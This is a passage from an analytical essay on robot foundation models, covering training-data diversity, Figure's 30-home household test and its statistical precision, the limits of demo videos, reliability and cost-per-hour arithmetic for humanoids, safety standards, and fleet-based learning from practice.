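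The evidence so far favours varied training data for robustness in new settings. Wu and colleagues recommend adding new kinds of object before recording more demonstrations with each one. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) treats diversity and hours of human video as separate quantities to scale. The model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) learned from varied, non-repetitive recordings and could then adapt to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured play.

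Variety is harder to count than hours, though, and more of it doesn't improve every measure. Generalist AI compared eight training datasets, which ranged from recordings of set tasks to recordings of people doing whatever they liked. On tests of dexterity, the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error. The model trained on two kinds of recording from one supplier had the highest error of the eight, but it did very well on another measure, which penalises movements unlike those in the demonstrations. The company suggests that models with this profile may learn better from later trial and error. The best dataset may therefore depend on how a company plans to train the robot afterwards.

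It is also unclear whether training data should include mistakes. Xu and colleagues got better results from cleaner demonstrations, while *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from low-quality recordings that teams usually throw away. The two findings are compatible. The peg-inserting robot copied whatever it saw, so confusing examples hurt its performance. LDA-1B also learns how the world responds to an action, so it can learn from a dropped cup what happens when a grip is too loose. The humanoid maker 1X likewise reports that its world model improves with more data from robots acting on their own. If this works widely, robots could learn from much of what they record at work, including their failures.

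Researchers know even less about speed, because most of these studies count successes and ignore how long the robot took. Alibaba's team found that people in the videos moved much faster than teleoperated robots, so it slowed the videos by a factor of 1.7 to 4 to match. This made the data consistent, but it also removed examples of how quickly a person can do the job. A robot that imitates slow demonstrations more accurately will still be slow, and none of the fitted curves predict how much data would make it faster.

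## How well robots do in unfamiliar homes and on new tasks

Xiaomi's robots stored shoes and tidied sofas in rooms they had never seen, but their model had trained on those chores. Most tests of generalization mix the new with the familiar like this, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what was new. In a different home, the height of the bed and the space to walk around it change. A different task can require a sequence of movements that nobody has recorded. A different robot may be unable to copy a familiar movement because its arms are longer or it has only one arm. Companies call success in any of these cases "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no training for whatever was new.

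### Three homes in 2025

Physical Intelligence released π0.5, the successor to π0, in April 2025. According to the explainer *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, the company tested the model on long chores, such as cleaning the kitchen, making the bed and putting the laundry away, in three homes that were not in its training data. The robot planned its own steps and recovered from some mistakes. Earlier vision-language-action models had, by the explainer's account, a success rate of essentially zero in unfamiliar kitchens. π0.5 was therefore real progress, but it is still far from working in any home.

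Physical Intelligence also retrained the model several times, leaving out a different kind of data each time. Only about 400 hours of recordings came from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests. The rest of the training data included web images and text, older recordings from other robots, and recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. In a test unlike the training data, the full model followed 94% of its instructions. The rate fell to 80% without the web data, to 67% without the older robot recordings, and to 33% without the recordings from other homes. On more familiar requests, removing the web data made no difference to how often the robot followed instructions, so testing only those requests would not have shown the web data's benefit.

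### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, the humanoid maker Figure ran a much larger test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced the results on X. Fox (2026) explains in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure had trained earlier versions of its model on data from the places where the robots would work. This time Figure collected no data in the homes. It also set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test, then had an AI model and a person check that none of them appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores.

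Figure first trained its new model, Helix 2.5, on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week. Figure then fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, using recordings made outside the 30 homes, so the robot had learned how to make a bed but had never seen the beds or rooms in those homes. Figure didn't change any version between homes.

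PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces Figure's rules and trial counts. Partly finished chores did not count toward the headline score, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | Standard for success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tidying | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
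| Folding | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Many reports give the overall rate without Index as 9%, because Figure's text does, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

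Tidying has the lowest score mainly because there are so many toys. If the robot had the same independent chance of clearing each of the 14 toys, a 40% chance of clearing them all would mean about a 94% chance for each one. The same calculation gives about an 89% chance of handling each towel correctly.

The comparison model had the same design and trained on the same chore recordings, but it skipped Index and started from random numbers, so it learned about homes only from those recordings. Helix 02, like π0, had started from a vision-language model that could already recognise towels and beds. The experiment shows that training on Index is far better than no broad training at all, but it doesn't show how much Index would add to a model that started from a vision-language model.

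Helix 2.5 had probably also seen many people make beds. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that none of the tested chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index training data. Even 1.9% can be a lot of video. By September people were uploading about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads would be nearly 1,000 hours.

This test is most relevant to the unaided household, because a household robot must work in whatever home its buyer has. It also covers half of quick transfer, since moving to a new home required no new data, but each chore still needed its own recordings and its own version of the model.

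### How precise the 56% is

Even if the robot's true success rate never changed, another 420 trials would give a slightly different total by chance. For independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured success rate and n the number of trials. With 237 successes in 420 trials, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 52% and 61%. With 90 trials, it would have been about 10 points.

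But trials in the same home aren't independent. They share a carpet, a bed and the same narrow gap beside the wall, and a robot that gets stuck in that gap once will probably get stuck there again. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per home, here 14 on average, and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (no more than results from different homes) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the margin grows to about 7 points, and if it is 0.3, to between 10 and 11. If all the trials in each home came out the same way, the 420 trials would carry no more information than 30, and the margin would be about 18 points. Calculating ρ would take the results for each home, which the totals don't reveal.

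Under any of these assumptions, the gap between 8% and 56% is too large to be due to chance, but the five-point gap between towels and beds could be.

Figure recorded at least one success in every home, but this doesn't rule out homes where the robot would always fail. If the robot always failed in 10% of such homes, a sample of 30 would include none of those homes about 4% of the time. A sample of three, as in π0.5's test, would include none of them 73% of the time.

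None of these formulas accounts for a biased choice of homes. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology outlet, describes the rentals as still looking like 30 well-lit show flats. According to 爱范儿, they may have lacked clutter such as Lego bricks on the carpet, charging cables between the sofa cushions and a child's pile of toys blocking the way. More trials in similar flats would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't show how the robot copes with such clutter.

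### The dispute over the failures

Two rivals criticised the result soon after Figure published it. One of them, Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. His own company had reported folding 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. As 极客公园 notes, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment while each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is still far above Figure's 62% for towels, although the cloth, the setting and the rules were different.

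Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, called the numbers proof that imitation learning doesn't generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time. This definition conflates generalization with reliability. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time both in its own laboratory and in a stranger's home is unreliable, but it performs no worse in the unfamiliar place.

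Separating the two problems requires knowing how the robot does in a familiar place. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, using half as much chore-specific data, succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where it had trained. This suggests that many of the 183 failures would have happened in a familiar home too, though a comparison between two different models can't settle the matter. If so, Figure may gain more from making the robot better at each chore than from preparing it for more kinds of home.

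Three chores are also a small part of housework. 爱范儿 would have liked to see the robot wipe mirrors and cook meals too, and suggests that 10 to 12 chores at 80–90% would make limited home trials attractive. Such a robot would still be far from able to run a household for months.

### New instructions and new robots

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They used fewer homes than Figure did, but much more varied instructions. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying objects, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed far more of them than π0.5 and π0.6.

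The team measured the share of individual instructions the robot followed, which is more forgiving than Figure's measure. A robot that follows each of five instructions 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is now so varied that they can't easily tell how new an instruction is, so they designed tasks that contradict the data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed food going the other way. A model that just repeated the usual actions for such a scene would fail both tests, and π0.7 did much better on them than its predecessors.

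On the microwave task, it needed a second model, which generates an image of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. That model had learned from a huge number of web images, so it could show the food in the fridge even though no robot had ever put it there. This is some evidence for Levine's premise that robots can build on knowledge from outside robotics.

The company had recorded clothes-folding only on a small pair of arms mounted at one edge of a table, but it tested π0.7 on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. π0.7 got about as far through folding a shirt as the company's most experienced teleoperators did on their first attempt with the same arms. The teleoperators would presumably have improved with practice, so the result is weak evidence of how π0.7 would compare with someone used to the arms. The test also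 measured progress through the task, so a half-folded shirt earned partial credit.

Another test shows that the model can adapt its method to a robot's body. To put a shirt in a bag, a small two-armed robot has to hold the bag open with one arm and insert the shirt with the other. A single UR5e arm is tall enough to do the whole task, and π0.7 used this one-armed method on the UR5e even though all the recordings of the task came from the small robot. If such transfer becomes dependable, a factory that buys a new type of arm could keep using its old recordings.

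Tasks that nobody has recorded are still harder. π0.7 couldn't quite load the air fryer on its own, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The team also coached it through toasting a bagel, with instructions such as "open the toaster oven", "turn the bottom right knob" and "fetch a plate from the cabinet". The team can then train a model on the coach's instructions to take over the coach's role, so that the robot does the task without human help.

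Coaching could make quick transfer much cheaper, because a shop assistant can describe a job without knowing how to teleoperate a robot. But it works only if the robot can already carry out each step. It also helps less with running a household unaided, because nobody would be there to explain an unfamiliar appliance.

### What a video can hide

The published counts matter more than the footage because they include the failures. Figure's comparison model failed 92% of the time but still had 35 successful runs, which could be edited into an impressive video. Adcock posted about four hours of Helix 2.5 footage, which is unusually generous but still a selection. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), another Chinese report, says that folding four towels took more than five minutes in the video. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would have lasted over seven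 hours.

Playback speed can hide how slow a robot is. A robot that takes five minutes on four towels looks much faster at triple speed, and even normal-speed footage can have the pauses cut out. The job in the tidying video took about a minute and a half, or six or seven seconds per toy if there were as many toys as in the trials. A viewer can't tell whether that was a typical run without an uncut recording and a visible clock.

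A video also doesn't show what the robot practised beforehand or how people prepared the room. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described the model's dishwasher demonstration as probably the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. But Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it worked, which a viewer couldn't tell from the footage. Videos can also show people helping. In the Helix 2.5 tidying video, staff scatter the toys and a person hands the robot its basket, which someone living alone would want the robot to fetch itself.

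Hidden teleoperation is the hardest to rule out, because a person steering the robot from another room never appears on camera. Elon Musk asked whether people had remotely operated the robot in one of Figure's Helix 02 demonstrations. Adcock replied that it was fully autonomous, but Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* noted that nobody had independently verified this. Musk's question was reasonable, since 1X's household robot Neo relies on remote operators for almost anything complicated, including fetching water from the fridge and folding a sweater, according to 爱范儿.

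Figure and Physical Intelligence ran all the tests described here themselves. Researchers at Epoch AI provide an outside assessment. They choose industrial, household and navigation tasks and judge whichever robot does each one best on its success rate, speed, cost, and how well it works in new places and with new objects. They exclude scripted and teleoperated robots. But they can assess only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments, so they depend partly on what companies choose to show.

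An independent version of Figure's test would be fairly easy to set up. Outsiders would pick occupied homes at random, choose the chores only after Figure had stopped changing its model, check that nobody was controlling the robot, and publish the results of every trial for each home.

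## How reliable and cheap a robot must be to be worth paying for

An outside test would show how often a robot fails, but a customer also needs to know how much each failure costs. A robot that folds nine towels out of ten saves work if the tenth is only left crumpled. But if someone has to stand by in case it gets stuck, the robot may be worth nothing to the customer, because that person could have folded the towels instead.

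### How small error rates add up

Most jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without an error 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 36% of the time. To complete 99 out of 100 such jobs without an error, it can fail on only about one step in 2,000.

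This underestimates a robot that can correct its own mistakes. Suppose the robot that gets 95% of steps right notices every failure and can retry once with the same odds. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole job 95% of the time. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as learning to make fewer mistakes. But retrying only works when the robot notices the mistake and can undo it, as it can with a dropped towel but not a broken egg.

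Mistakes that nobody notices can be the most expensive. If a packing robot puts the wrong item in one box out of 200 and packs 60 boxes an hour, it sends out a wrong order about every three hours. If each wrong order costs the seller $20 in postage and refunds, the mistakes add $6 to the cost of each hour the robot works. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

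### How many robots one person can look after

Suppose a robot does 60 actions an hour and fails on 2% of them, and each failure takes three minutes of a remote helper's time. The robot then fails 1.2 times an hour on average and needs 3.6 minutes of help, so one person can look after about 16 robots. If it fails on 20% of its actions, it needs 36 minutes of help an hour, and one person can look after fewer than two. The customer is then paying for the robots and for most of the labour they were supposed to replace.

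Even 16 robots is optimistic, because failures don't come at regular intervals. Sixteen robots need about 58 minutes of help an hour, so a robot that gets stuck will often have to wait for the helper. If failures happen at random and the time to fix them varies around three minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average stop of nearly ten minutes per failure. With ten robots, the average falls to about five and a half minutes.

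Queues get much worse when many robots fail for the same reason. According to Brooks, this happened to the driverless taxi company Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late and waiting cars blocked junctions. A warehouse could have a similar problem if a supplier changed its packaging and every robot got stuck on the new boxes. Brooks expects the intervention rate to determine whether driverless cars are profitable, and the arithmetic is the same for robots.

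### How many trials it takes to prove a robot is reliable

A company that promises a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A robot that fails exactly 0.1% of the time gets through n trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials. If the robot fails once, the company needs about 4,700 trials. If Figure's robot had succeeded in all 420 of its household trials, this would only have shown, at the same confidence level, that its failure rate was below about 0.7%.

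At 60 actions an hour, 3,000 trials of a single action take 50 hours. If each trial is a complete 20-step job, they take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts, which 25 robots working one shift a day could finish in a five-day week. Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the model version and conditions tested. A company that frequently updates its robots must therefore keep repeating the test or argue that the update made nothing worse.

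Serious accidents ought to be much rarer than failed grips, so it takes far longer to show that they are rare enough. Agility Robotics says its Digit humanoids have operated for more than 65,000 hours (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Even if nobody was seriously hurt in that time, the same calculation would only rule out a rate above one serious injury per 22,000 hours. At that rate, a warehouse running 150 robots for one shift a day would have about 14 serious injuries a year. These robots also worked behind barriers, so their record shows even less about how safe they would be among people.

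### What an hour of robot work costs

To compare a robot with a worker, a customer needs the cost of a useful hour, meaning the amount of work a person would do in an hour:

cost per useful hour = ((P/L + M) / H + h × w) / s.

P is the purchase price including set-up, L is the robot's lifetime in years, M is the yearly cost of maintenance, and H is the hours the robot actually runs in a year. A person spends a share h of each running hour helping the robot, and w is that person's hourly cost. The robot's speed as a share of a person's is s. The formula leaves out electricity, interest and floor space.

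Robot prices vary widely. Lichtenberg cites Bank of America's estimate that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies spend $90,000–100,000 to produce each pilot robot. The Chinese company Unitree already sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, less than half the 2025 estimate for parts alone, so humanoids clearly differ greatly from one another.

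Agility's September 2026 stock-market filing gives unusually detailed prices for Digit, a humanoid robot that companies use for work. According to Crowe, a customer can rent the latest Digit for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for set-up, or buy it for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for set-up and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life Agility assumes, renting costs an average of $107,000 a year and buying costs $80,000.

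*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis for the venture capital firm Dynamo, compares the rent for a robot with American warehouse pay. The median wage for people who move materials by hand is about $18 an hour. Payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's fee, bring the employer's cost to roughly $24–28 an hour.

The table lists the other inputs for a rough comparison.

| Input | Value | Basis |
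|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 years | Agility's assumption for Digit; **assumed** to hold for the Chinese robot |
| Maintenance of the Chinese robot | $15,000 a year | **Assumed** equal to Agility's own cost of servicing a Digit |
| Scheduled work | 2,000 hours a year per shift | **Assumed** |
| Uptime | 90% of scheduled hours | **Assumed** |
| Speed | 80% of a person's | **Assumed** |
| Help | 3.6 or 36 minutes an hour | **Assumed**, from failure rates of 2% and 20% |
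| Helper's cost | $26 an hour | **Assumed**, the middle of the $24–28 range |

With these inputs, a useful hour costs:

| Robot | Two shifts, 2% failures | Two shifts, 20% failures | One shift, 2% failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese humanoid, at the cost of its parts | $10 | $27 | $17 |
| Digit, bought | $30 | $47 | $58 |
| Digit, rented | $39 | $57 | $76 |

The first row is a lower limit, because no company can sell a robot for the cost of its parts. But a higher price would matter little. If the Chinese robot cost $70,000, a useful hour over two shifts would cost about $2.40 more. Raising its failure rate from 2% to 20% would add more than $17, making it as expensive as a human worker. By the same arithmetic, the fall in parts costs that Bank of America expects by 2030 would save $1.25 an hour.

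The investment bank William Blair predicts that humanoids could cost less than $10 an hour to run by the early 2030s, once the cost of each robot falls to $20,000–30,000. Judging by the figures above, a dependable robot could meet that target. At a 20% failure rate, however, human help alone costs almost $20 per useful hour, so the robot would miss the target even if it were free.

Sankar's own estimate is more favourable to Digit. He calculates that renting one costs about $49 an hour on a single shift and matches the cost of labour at about two shifts. But he divides the rent by operating hours, so he assumes Digit works as fast as a person and never needs help. With the speed, uptime and help assumed here, Digit would have to work about three shifts to match the cost of labour. A post by Paradi Lab (2026), an investor, puts Digit's accuracy at around 98% at two customers, which would fit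 the lower failure rate, although the post doesn't define accuracy.

Speed is the most uncertain of these inputs. A BMW manager said the Figure humanoids on trial at its South Carolina plant are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). A rented Digit working two shifts would cost about $63 per useful hour if it worked at half a person's speed instead of 80%.

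The five-year lifetime may also be too long. Sankar notes that Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, mostly robots at work, by $2.8 million in 2025. He suspects that older models had become obsolete early. If a customer who bought a Digit had to replace it after three years, a useful hour would cost $40 rather than $30.

But Agility's prices could fall a lot. Sankar says the parts for each Digit cost about $150,000, and that the company hopes to cut this to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 when it makes 10,000. If parts cost $30,000 and delivery and servicing costs stayed the same, Agility could break even at about $10 per useful hour. To reach that volume, it first has to find customers for thousands of robots at the higher prices.

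### How batteries limit working hours

The 90% uptime in the table depends on fast charging. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and then charges in nine minutes. It can work at most 91% of the time, so 90% uptime leaves almost no time for repairs. If charging took an hour, the robot could work only 60% of the time, and renting it would cost about $58 per useful hour over two shifts instead of $39. A customer who needed uninterrupted work would also have to rent extra robots to cover for those charging.

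### What a household gets for $499 a month

1X rents out its household humanoid for $499 a month, far less than Digit costs, but most homes don't have two shifts' worth of housework a day. If the robot works two hours a day at half a person's speed (both figures are assumptions), it does in a month the chores a person could do in 30 hours, which works out to about $17 per hour of human work.

The time the owner spends helping the robot can cancel this out. If the owner spends 15 minutes of every hour the robot works fetching things and freeing it when it gets stuck, the household saves only 15 hours a month and pays $33 for each. If helping takes 30 minutes of every hour, the household saves no time, even though the robot has done 30 hours' worth of chores.

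1X can spare the owner some of this by having remote operators do the difficult parts, but it has to pay them. If operators controlled the robot for a fifth of its 60 hours a month at the same $26 an hour, they would cost $312 of the $499 rent. 1X could still charge that rent if it paid operators much less or accepted a loss in return for the data. A low rent is therefore weak evidence that a household robot is already cheap to run.

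### Why an emergency stop is hard for a robot that has to balance

Even a robot that is cheap and reliable enough for a job may have to work behind a fence. Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot could work only behind barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can surround each of 150 warehouse robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

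An arm on a fixed base is easier to run without a safety fence. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the 2025 standard for industrial robots limits how hard a robot may press on a person, and distinguishes between pushing someone who can move away and clamping someone who can't. If something goes wrong, cutting the power stops the arm, and its brakes hold it in place. A broken wire or crashed computer can trigger the same shutdown, so the arm stops safely even when its control system fails.

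A walking robot would fall over without power, so in an emergency it has to stop, keep its balance and perhaps sit down. For those few seconds it still needs power, sensors and a computer, any of which may be what failed. Engineers therefore have to build a safety system that keeps working when other parts of the robot fail. The Italian company Generative Bionics uses separate safety-critical controls for this, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Digit 5 detects people nearby and stops or sits to avoid a collision, although Claims Journal notes that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

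Safety standards for robots that must balance to stay upright aren't finished. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* explains that falls and attempts to regain balance don't fit the existing standards for robot cells or driverless trucks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new standard for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. ISO still lists the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft. It covers only the robots, and a second part will cover how companies install and use them.

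Manufacturers aren't waiting for the safety standard to be finished. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected the first humanoids to work outside safety fences by about April 2028. Until the standard is ready, each customer has to judge whether a robot is safe enough without an agreed test. Research may not resolve this quickly. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lagged behind the technology and that relatively few researchers were working on them.

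### Which jobs robots can do first

A robot is easiest to justify for work that is repetitive, easy to fence off and little harmed by mistakes, and that keeps the robot busy for at least two shifts. Stacking plastic bins, which Agility's previous Digit robot was best known for, is a good example. The bins are all alike, a dropped one probably won't break, and people have little reason to be nearby.

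But these are also the jobs that simpler machines do best. *‘The question is really just how long it will take’* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that single-task industrial robots already work with a speed and precision that humanoids struggle to match. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as Carscoops reports. A general-purpose robot therefore needs work that varies too much for a conveyor belt but not so much that the robot keeps needing help. It may not need legs. General Motors is testing arms and hands without them, which avoids the problem of balance.

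Jobs such as packing mixed orders and folding laundry come next, because the objects vary but most mistakes are cheap to fix. Homes come much later. A household robot works fewer hours, so each hour must cover more of its rent, and often nobody is around to help it. ISO's draft doesn't cover homes, where other standards apply. Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that children, pets and clutter make a home far harder to predict than a factory. He thinks humanoid companies are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems that learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services, so he has an interest in saying this, but homes are less predictable than fenced warehouses.

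Care for old or sick people is probably harder still. Digit 5 avoids hurting people by stopping when they come too close, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them and take their weight. It would need to do this safely every time, because a mistake could break a hip. Generative Bionics is covering its humanoid with sensors for force, pressure and proximity, which should help here. But the company will first test the robot in a shipyard, in early 2027, and expects a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

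## Whether deployed robots have begun to improve from their own work

A robot that is too expensive at first could become worth paying for if it needs less human help every month. Levine's forecast relies on the data flywheel to reduce that help. Research teams have shown that robots get better at a task by practising it. But companies publish little about how their robots' performance changes over time, so it is harder to tell whether paid work has started to improve robots in the same way.

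### Where the loop can break

For the flywheel to work, companies must deploy robots, the robots' work must produce usable data, the data must improve the robots, and the improved robots must increase demand.

Deployments can end before the robots have learned much. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms in its warehouses. Four months later it added a note to its article, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), saying it no longer used Blue Jay in operations. Amazon kept the underlying technology, but a system stops collecting data from its work when it is taken out of service.

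Robots can also work for years without producing usable data. Somebody has to save the recordings, and the data has to show which attempts succeeded. A customer may not want a supplier to copy video from inside its warehouse.

Even good recordings may not make a robot better. Amin and colleagues point out that a model that only copies its own past behaviour learns to repeat its mistakes. The type of model may matter too. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues that VLAs like those the robot company Telexistence has deployed have limited ability to generalize, because they turn images into movements without predicting what will happen next. AWS favours models that also predict future camera views. These presumably need more computing power, which AWS sells.

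The last step depends on customers. If a robot already packs boxes well enough, a slightly better one may not win any new orders. Some of the money from new orders also has to reach whoever trains the model.

For a company's data to keep growing by the same percentage each year, every 10% increase in the total must lead to roughly 10% more work. In Xiaomi's test, failures were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of about −0.3, so 10% more data would cut failures by only about 3%. That 3% reduction would have to win the company 10% more work. This could happen when a robot is about to become cheaper than a worker, because many customers might then order at once. At other times, data growth would slow unless the company added data from elsewhere. But a robot may learn more from an hour of its own work than from an hour of Xiaomi's recordings, because its own work includes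 the mistakes it makes.

### Six signs that the flywheel is turning

A company can truthfully say its robots learn on the job even if they learn very little. Six measurements would show how much the robots learn and whether customers notice.

| Measurement | Sign that the flywheel is turning |
|---|---|
| Hours of paid work without help | The total grows, not counting test runs and demonstrations |
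| Intervention rate on a fixed task | People step in less often each month at the same site |
| Share of training data from paid work | Paid work replaces recordings that the company has to pay for |
| Data and days needed for a new task or site | Each new customer takes less of both than the one before |
| Repeat orders | Customers who have used the robots order more of them |
| Carry-over between customers | Data from one customer improves the robots at another |

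### What robots have learned from practice

Robots were learning from their own attempts long before the current boom. Palihapitiya describes two studies from 2018. In one, up to 14 robots made more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects. In the other, a model learned from more than 580,000 attempts and then grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Early researchers favoured grasping because a robot can detect whether it is holding something, so nobody has to judge each attempt.

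Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 needed far fewer attempts in late 2025, probably because it started from a model with broad training. In each of two rounds, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts on four robots, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of successful folds per hour rose by half over the two rounds.

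Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Each round included 600 attempts that the robots made alone and 360 in which people could step in to correct them. Compared with the start, the robots completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round but twice as many after the second.

The team also used practice to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid out the shirt in a way that often caused this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This kind of repair would help a company whose customer keeps complaining about the same mistake. But the practice still required people to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

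*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a much larger test with up to 96 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. The team started with π0 and taught it each task through demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then practised without further human examples.

When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recordings from just before the end. It then searched all the robots' successful attempts for moments that looked similar and had the arms in similar positions. The model trained more often on what the robots had done at those moments. A robot that kept missing a power socket could therefore learn from another that had approached the socket from nearly the same position and got the plug in. Operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

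The team then tested each model 120 times on two robots that had not taken part in the practice.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
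| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

On average, the failure rate fell from 19% to 2.7%. The models also outperformed people controlling the same type of robot remotely, who packed the phone correctly in only 75% of attempts. Practice can therefore make a robot better than teleoperated demonstrations, although a person packing by hand would be much harder to beat.

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet produced more data. The success rate for packing a phone was 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. Six times as much practice therefore cut failures by a factor of eight, a much faster improvement than Xiaomi's. That factor is uncertain because the larger fleet's model failed only twice in 120 trials, but the result supports the idea that an hour of practice can improve a model more than an hour of general recordings.

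Practice with only eight robots made the model worse at both packing the phone and assembling the stool. The team suggests that a small fleet may not record a wide enough variety of successes to learn from. If the same is true of paid work, a start-up with a handful of robots might be unable to improve its model from the work they do, while a competitor with a hundred robots could.

Across the fleet of 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted the affected robot while the others kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

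These results show that data from a fleet can make robots better, but the robots were not working for customers. They repeated set tasks at tables, and each task had its own model. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a loop in which robots doing many different tasks improve one shared model, which is closer to what a company selling general-purpose robots would need.

### What paid work has added

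Ambi's parcel-sorting machines come closest to a complete flywheel. They collected 22 robot-years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about seven seconds per parcel. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people then help. Three drops an hour would be about one parcel in 170.

Goldberg says the data has improved the machines and helped Ambi move into stacking, which he calls very different from sorting. This is evidence that data from one job can help with another. But he gives the drop rate at only one point in time, and Ambi's engineers also improve the machines by hand, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the data, or how long stacking would have taken to develop without it.

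The best evidence for a general model comes from Weave, whose laundry-folding robots run on Physical Intelligence's π0.6. Physical Intelligence made two versions of the model, one with Weave's data in its broad training and one without. Both were then fine-tuned.

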